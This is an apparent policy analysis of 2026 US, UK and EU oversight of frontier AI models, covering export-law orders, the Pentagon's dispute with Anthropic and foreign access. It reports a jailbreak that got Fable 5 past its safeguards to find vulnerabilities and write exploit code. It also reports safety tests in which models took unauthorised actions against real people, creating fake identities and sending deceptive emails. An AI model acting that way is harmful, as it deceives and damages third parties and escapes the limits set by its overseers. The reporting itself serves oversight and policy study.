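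Others saw an advantage in the exemption, because companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia support open-weight models and had campaigned against restricting them too early. They argue that open models increase competition and help defenders.

The exemption also covers the strongest Chinese models, since most of the best open models come from China. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. He is right that Moonshot has little reason to seek U.S. government approval. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the treatment of open models could help Chinese companies, which the administration presumably doesn't want.

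The exemption for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can't recall published weights, so a month of testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The administration may have judged that American open models weren't yet capable enough to need a review, or that it couldn't justify burdening their developers while Chinese developers released similar models freely. Both reasons will weaken if an American company prepares to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos.

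### The releases of autumn 2026

OpenAI had released Astra by early September. Its possible Critical rating made it an obvious candidate for review, but people involved in the process told Axios that several basic points were still unsettled, including how companies should approach the government, who would review the models, and how to define a covered model. The order doesn't require the government or a developer to announce a designation, so outsiders can't tell from a launch whether the NSA had designated the model or whether officials had used their 30 days.

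By the autumn, the government's clearest role was in deciding who could use a model with most of its cyber safeguards off. The government took part in reviewing applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, which included Glasswing's members. This is consistent with CNBC's account that the government approved the Glasswing list. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic released Astra and Fable 5.2 to the general public with their cyber restrictions in place.

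The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm, Axios found. Without a reporting rule, the public depends on companies to voluntarily disclose incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. A review that starts shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent that break-in.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU also examine frontier models, but neither has officials choose the customers.

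| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order; officially voluntary | Voluntary cooperation with developers | Binding law with penalties |
| Main activity | Testing for up to 30 days before partners get the model | Testing for safety and security risks before release | Legal duties on providers, including incident reports |
| Role in choosing users | Helps select trusted partners | None | None |

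The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release by arrangement with leading developers. Skadden considers this role more institutionalised than the one the US order created, though both are voluntary. The institute can get deep access to models. In cybersecurity evaluations in July, it switched off key cyber classifiers for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and gave both models internet access. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails to real software maintainers.

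The institute made these findings public, so customers and other governments could take them into account. It has no power to delay a release or remove a customer. Its access also depends on developers' willingness to share, so Conner's question about foreign governments is important to Britain. If the US framework prevents early sharing, British testers might not see an American model until its general release.

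The EU's AI Act is compulsory, and providers of general-purpose models face significant penalties if they don't comply. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to regulators, a step the US framework doesn't include. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That could cut off every user in the EU at once, but it doesn't involve officials approving individual customers.

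## Export law used to withdraw a model

American officials have no recall power like the one in Article 93, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved a similar result using export law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The department lifted its last restrictions 18 days later, on 30 June. No court decided whether the order was legal.

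### The order of 12 June

The dispute began with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm or deny this at a House hearing in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

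The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

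Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, citing a person close to Anthropic, that officials had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release. The person also said officials first contacted Anthropic about the problem on 12 June, the day of the order. If so, Anthropic had only hours to respond, and its refusal to withdraw the model is weak evidence of recklessness.

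The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required Anthropic to have a licence to export either model to any destination, or to give access to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers. The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

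To keep Fable 5 available to Americans, Anthropic would have had to check citizenship or immigration papers for everyone who wanted to use it. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The identity documents that Anthropic already collected from some users would not have been enough either. Under the export rules, someone on a student visa counts as a foreign person but a permanent resident with a foreign passport doesn't, and both might hold the same kind of American driving licence.

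### How access came back

Commerce began to relax the order two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick removed the licence requirement for releasing Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

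Officials knew which organisations would receive Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. That may explain why they exempted Mythos even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable, and Amazon had already got past Fable's. The exemption also suggests that nationality had been a poor test of who was dangerous, since foreign citizens employed by listed companies could now use Mythos while other foreigners, such as a Canadian accountant, still couldn't use Fable.

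On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls in a letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had led some of the talks. He wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier to block the reported technique. It also announced four commitments to the government:

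- Officials will get expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff will help with the testing.
- Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
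- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and testing standard.

Anthropic was already doing some of this, having worked with federal testers for nearly two years. It is hard to tell how much the promises mattered compared with the new classifier. When Commerce approved the first exemption, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. Lutnick's letter mentioned only "significant progress" and a commitment to work on protocols, standards and releases.

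The end of the licence requirement did not immediately restore everyone's access. On 30 June, with the requirement no longer in force, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when the rest of its Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos 5.

### The two authorities Commerce cited

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under the main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company usually checks a public control list to see whether its product needs a licence. BIS can also privately notify a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule.

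Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the letters usually concern particular buyers and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two sources of authority:

- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
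- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), part of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries. They include China, Russia and Venezuela.

The order could be lawful only if export law covers a model like Fable, if giving someone access counts as exporting it, and if these provisions extend to every foreigner in the world.

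### Whether a model is a controlled item

The weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law, because they are a file that someone could send abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put certain model weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The regulations therefore still contained a category for weights in June 2026. Commerce named "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" as the things it was controlling, rather than relying on that category.

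Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had never before claimed control over a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. For the blueprint of a missile part, for example, the other item is the missile. Lutnick's letter didn't identify any such item for Claude. The definition includes the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, so its drafters can't have had systems like Claude in mind.

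The government could argue that Mythos 5 is required to develop certain cyberweapons. That argument might hold for a weapon that exploits a flaw no other tool could find. It is harder to make about a model that people mostly use for ordinary office work and programming, and whose answers about hacking are often available elsewhere.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it plausible that Anthropic might also have claimed an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. But to show that it had disseminated Fable, Anthropic would have to treat access to the model as a way of distributing the software, which would conflict with its stronger argument that users never receive the technology at all. The exception would also be little help for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had made available only to selected partners.

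### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

Exporting ordinarily means sending something out of the country. The regulations also cover deemed exports, in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a French citizen without permanent residency, the law treats this as an export to France.

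This rule probably applies to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that enforcing it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Customers, by contrast, send a prompt and get text back without seeing the model's weights, source code or design.

Commerce's earlier statements mostly support Anthropic here. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS also issued advisory opinions on cloud services in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The first concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the long-standing position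 was that foreigners could use software on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The opinions were BIS's own readings of its rules, so the agency could presumably change its interpretation. But it still had all three on its website in June, where companies could still rely on them, and Lutnick gave no general explanation in his letter of why they no longer apply.

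In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items covered by the regulations. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. That reading is reasonable, but a vote by one chamber in 2026 is only modest evidence of what a 2018 statute means. If the bill became law, Commerce would still have to show that a model is an item covered by the regulations.

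The government has two better arguments than equating access with export. One relies on distillation. If a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, then selling access may eventually transfer the technology, as sending the weights would. Anthropic's own reports of Chinese companies making millions of exchanges with Claude would support this argument.

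The Harvard Law Review essay replies by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code for the computer to run. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code with a lot of work, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The essay argues that a chatbot's answer likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

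The comparison is imperfect because copying models through their answers has become a large, organised business. But the distillation argument is far too broad. It would apply to Anthropic's older models, which companies were also copying but Commerce left alone. It would also make one question from a tourist part of the same export as ten million from a laboratory. A rule against bulk copying would fit the danger much better.

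The other argument concerns the model's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some could count as technology, such as instructions needed to develop software for a cyberattack. The user receives these answers, so a release has clearly occurred. If Fable's safeguards can't reliably stop such answers, Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution.

This is probably the government's strongest argument, but Lutnick did not make it in his letter. He restricted the models as a whole, without specifying any dangerous outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help someone build. The argument would cover almost nothing that Fable writes. A court would also have to accept a ban on answers the model had not yet given, which closely resembles the potential access that BIS had said was not a release. The case for precaution also depends on how strong the evidence was that the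 safeguards were failing.

### From a list of countries to a worldwide ban

Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos 5's reported capabilities gave Commerce some public evidence for its concern about foreign military intelligence. But the firm found no precedent for using § 744.22, which is tied to particular countries, to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

Commerce could respond that a ban limited to those countries would be easy to evade. Resellers were already supplying Claude to people in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and someone in Beijing can use an account registered in Singapore. If Anthropic can't tell where Claude's answers end up, the risk of diversion exists wherever it has customers.

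This argument has some merit, but an account registered in Ohio can also serve a user in Beijing. The order left Americans free to use the models, at least on paper, while it barred people in allied countries who had no link to any intelligence service. Better checks against resale would have addressed both routes. Commerce could also have restricted Mythos-level hacking abilities and left the rest of Fable alone.

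The 2018 Act may be a better basis for a worldwide control because § 4817 concerns particular technologies rather than a set of foreign users, but its procedural requirements are a difficulty. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same ability, and who could decide to restore access.

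Kessler gave a partial answer at the July hearing. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said they didn't need to, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His answer explains how BIS normally handles letters, but not how Claude came to qualify as an emerging technology.

Other laws would not obviously have served the government better. The Treasury imposes sanctions under emergency economic powers, and its Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services. However, the statute behind those powers bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers.

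### How serious the bypass was

Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Cyber Security News (2026) reported that NSA reviewers, as well as Amazon executives, had raised concerns. If a public model really had given Mythos-level hacking capabilities to anyone who knew the right prompt, acting within hours would have been sensible, because attackers could have done lasting damage while lawyers debated what counts as an "export".

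Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic called the technique a borderline case. It said the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable's wide safety margin would normally have blocked.

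Those tests are good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, since a prompt that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones. Trying the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do would test this. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it published results only for the flaws Amazon had already found. The government published no results.

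Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. O'Brien reported that Stamos concluded Fable posed no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis. That was an exaggeration if Amazon's executives and the NSA's reviewers were as worried as reported, but more than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the restrictions.

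His objection also bears on the legal case, because Commerce had to find an unacceptable risk that the models would help foreign military intelligence. If Chinese intelligence officers could get the same help from a Chinese model, barring them from Fable protected very little. The government's best reply is that it was worried about what the bypass might expose next, and officials may have had classified reasons for that worry.

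Kessler told the House committee that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for assessing such risks. If Anthropic reported the center's findings accurately, its staff ended up endorsing even the original safeguards, whose supposed weakness had justified the order.

Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the order. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence against a purely personal motive, although it did not threaten OpenAI with prosecution as it had Anthropic.

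### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

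The company dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Diana Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, who said the underlying question was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open. Legion filed its complaint 11 days after the order, and the order ended a week later. Courts can seldom decide a new question of export law that fast, so officials could probably issue another short ban before a judge ruled on the theory behind it.

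### The rule Commerce wrote instead

Commerce has since written a general rule about remote access, but it covers chips, not models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts serving such customers on that scale.

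The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent the chips it would need to train its own model, but doesn't stop the company from sending prompts to Claude. Commerce based the new licence requirement on the movement and use of physical chips, so it didn't have to claim that using a computer remotely is an export. Wiley thinks the rule considerably narrows the old position on cloud services without overturning it.

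The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. This removed the control-list category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Export law is therefore less explicit about models than it was in June, when the category still existed, although Commerce had promised not to enforce it.

Mayer Brown had suggested a more orderly approach, in which officials could identify the technical features that worried them and then publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category that BIS keeps for items not yet on the main list. Developers could then see in advance whether a planned model would need a licence, and could challenge the definition. Commerce would have to apply that definition to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

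Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, thought the Biden administration's proposed rules were too complex but at least predictable. In his view, the Trump administration's missteps on AI policy showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on frontier releases. He told the House committee that, in the meantime, companies that don't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

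## Disputes with governments over terms of use and foreign access

When the Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, Anthropic had been in court with the Pentagon for three months over how the US military may use Claude. The June order showed other governments that they could lose access to American models overnight. In both disputes, governments treated AI capabilities as strategic assets that they wanted to use freely and, in the American case, keep from rivals.

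### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described its terms in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They were looser than the public terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, which existed only in the contract.

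In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still abusive.

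The first argument is about reliability, which the military could test. If a later Claude passed, Anthropic would have little reason to keep the ban. The second argument is harder to settle by testing because it relies on a company to make up for a gap in the law that Congress could close.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If so, the Pentagon had a practical objection, since a commander in combat can't wait for a company's approval. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer was writing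 for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court.

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular military operations, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklisting

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or possibly treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

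Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later, Michael sent Amodei a message about their latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

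Hegseth used two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Disputed conduct | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
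| Free speech | The government retaliated against protected speech | The Pentagon acted over a contract term |

The California court suspended the designation before it in March, but in April the Washington court refused to suspend the one before it. The Washington judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

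### The California ruling

Lin found that the government based its entire rationale on a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. By August the government had backed away from this claim. A deployed Claude Gov model doesn't change on its own, Anthropic can't access it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

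The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it. She also held that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

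One of Lin's more persuasive points was that officials hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage. From April, agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, and she did not rule that it had to accept Anthropic's terms.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

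The Washington appeals court considered a broader law and took a different view of the risk. When it heard the case in May, a government lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the claim that Anthropic had a kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

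His majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, developed this point. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes it at length. Anthropic had argued that it could not interfere with a model once it was deployed. The court answered that the Pentagon would need newer versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic's training shapes how each new version behaves. A supplier's ordinary influence over its own product could therefore count as a national security risk.

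To apply the 2018 law, the majority had to decide whether a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny", another word in the definition, to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it and denies a function by refusing a use. The court did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that motives were irrelevant.

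Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in the case, also thinks the ruling could be used to coerce contractors.

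The majority is right that a military relying on Claude also relies on Anthropic's next training run, and that tests might not reveal every change. But the military would depend on OpenAI or Google in the same way. Anthropic differed from them because it had rejected a contract term, and the Pentagon could have responded by not buying Claude. The majority answered that contractors also use Claude in their work, and that checking every such use would be slow and uncertain. This is a reasonable argument for keeping Claude out of sensitive systems, but a much weaker one for a definition of risk that could cover any supplier with terms of use.

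The government had also tried a narrower remedy. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. The memo deals with tampering, but it can't make a supplier train the next model for a use the supplier opposes.

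On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a fairly thin basis for a prediction. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands, while the California ruling, which the government was expected to appeal, sets aside the other one.

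Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain much of its military business. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

### Developers' own country rules

Developers excluded customers by country before the US government did. Anthropic already refused to serve China and some other places, and in September 2025 it extended the rule to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those places. It argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services.

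The rule applies wherever the customer operates. For example, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would lose access, while a Singaporean competitor could keep using Claude. This is much better targeted than the Commerce Department's ban on all foreign nationals, because it depends on who controls the customer rather than on employees' nationality. But it relies on Anthropic learning who owns the customer. The Chinese companies that copied Claude in 2026 used fake accounts and resellers, so the rule did little to stop them.

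### What other governments and their defenders received

Britain appears to have had some of the closest access of any foreign government. Its AI Security Institute tested both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Record reported that the US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency in December on the newly discovered cryptographic weaknesses. Officials can learn what a model can do by testing it, but that doesn't give British hospitals or banks access to it.

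Some foreign defenders got Mythos Preview. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing covered organisations in more than 15 countries. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the think tank RUSI, saw the expansion partly as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. She pointed out in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that Trump signed the order giving the US government an early look at new models on the same day as the expansion. After Commerce lifted the June export order, Anthropic was willing to readmit its remaining Glasswing partners but still had to coordinate the timing with the US government.

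Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models, using independent experts if it wishes. Hurel writes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Even if developers cooperated fully, officials would only be able to assess a model. A European electricity company would still need the developer's permission to use the model on its own code.

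According to Hurel, European leaders didn't discuss the export order when they met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in France in June, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The British tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't show whether the unpublished US framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments before release, because both took place before officials finished the framework in August.

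### An American advantage and shared software

The US government has a few reasons to restrict foreign access to the strongest models. The first country to get a model that finds security flaws can repair its own systems before others can attack them, and its intelligence agencies can look for flaws in other countries' systems. Each additional group of users also creates more chances for someone to steal an account, resell access or copy the model. An ally might protect the model less carefully than the United States would, or use it to find flaws and keep them secret.

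Allies can reply that their infrastructure runs much of the same software. A hospital in Germany may use the same operating system and browser as one in Ohio, so attackers can use the same flaw against both. Updates from Microsoft or Mozilla protect both hospitals, but Microsoft won't check software that a German supplier wrote for German hospitals. To check that software, German defenders need their own access to a frontier model, or help from someone who has it.

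Leaving allies exposed can also hurt Americans, since American banks exchange payments with European banks and American companies buy European software. The June order did not distinguish between models with most of their safeguards off and fixed products like Claude Security, but the argument for an American advantage is stronger for the models. Allies could get much of the defensive benefit from the fixed products, at less risk to the United States.

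The order also conflicted with the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for the rest of the world to adopt American AI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the government had "set fire to its own strategy" by excluding foreign users. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warned that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A government trying to keep a lead over China therefore has to consider which models other countries will use instead.

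### Hurel's case against treating access as a security matter

Hurel's broader argument is about "securitisation", a term from security studies for presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside normal politics. She accepts that frontier models matter to national security and that there are good reasons to give different users different levels of access. But she objects that a few companies and officials increasingly decide who gets access, using criteria that outsiders can't see or challenge.

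She expects three consequences. The first is fragmentation, with each company and government setting its own levels of access and people who are denied access having little recourse. Anthropic's published evidence requirements and appeal form partly address the lack of recourse, at least for penetration testers, but they don't help a foreign government that wants to know why the US government has left its agencies off a list.

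The second is that other countries are excluded and may then trust American companies less. The third, which she considers more serious, is capture. Without a common standard, each company negotiates with the government alone, and a company that officials have just designated a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. Companies may also want to cooperate because trusted-partner status is commercially valuable.

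Anthropic's experience partly supports the worry about capture. The company refused the Pentagon's terms in February and was still fighting the designation in June, when it promised the government earlier access to models and faster reports of jailbreaks. But it was also trying to end the export controls, so it is hard to say how much the Pentagon dispute contributed to those promises. A common standard might have strengthened Anthropic's position without removing the pressure from the government.

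Hurel also thinks the focus on restricted models distracts from basic security, such as login protection and checks on software suppliers. She cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model and built its own software around it, so restricting only the newest model wouldn't have stopped the attack. However, the same group might have done more damage with a stronger model such as Mythos.

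### How excluded countries have responded

Several governments and companies want models that Washington can't switch off. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed a package to support European open-source tools and the infrastructure for frontier AI. The French developer Mistral has been building defence models. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for defence, so a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, as Anthropic did.

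These efforts began before the June order, though the order probably made them more urgent. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and similar projects were already under way in Southeast Asia, India and the Middle East. American companies had also noticed the worry before June. After Trump announced sweeping tariffs in 2025, Microsoft promised to sue if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services. The promise might reassure customers facing a long cutoff, but a lawsuit would be little use against a ban as short as the June one.

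Using open-weight models is cheaper than building a national model. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Hurel notes that some open models are approaching the frontier on cyber tests, though closed ones still do better at the hardest exploitation work. A government that relies on open models may therefore have weaker defensive tools than an American partner, but once it has downloaded the weights, neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw them. Building a new frontier model would give it more control over the design, but that takes large numbers of advanced chips, and Washington also controls the export of the leading ones, which are American designs.

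## How long restriction keeps a capability scarce

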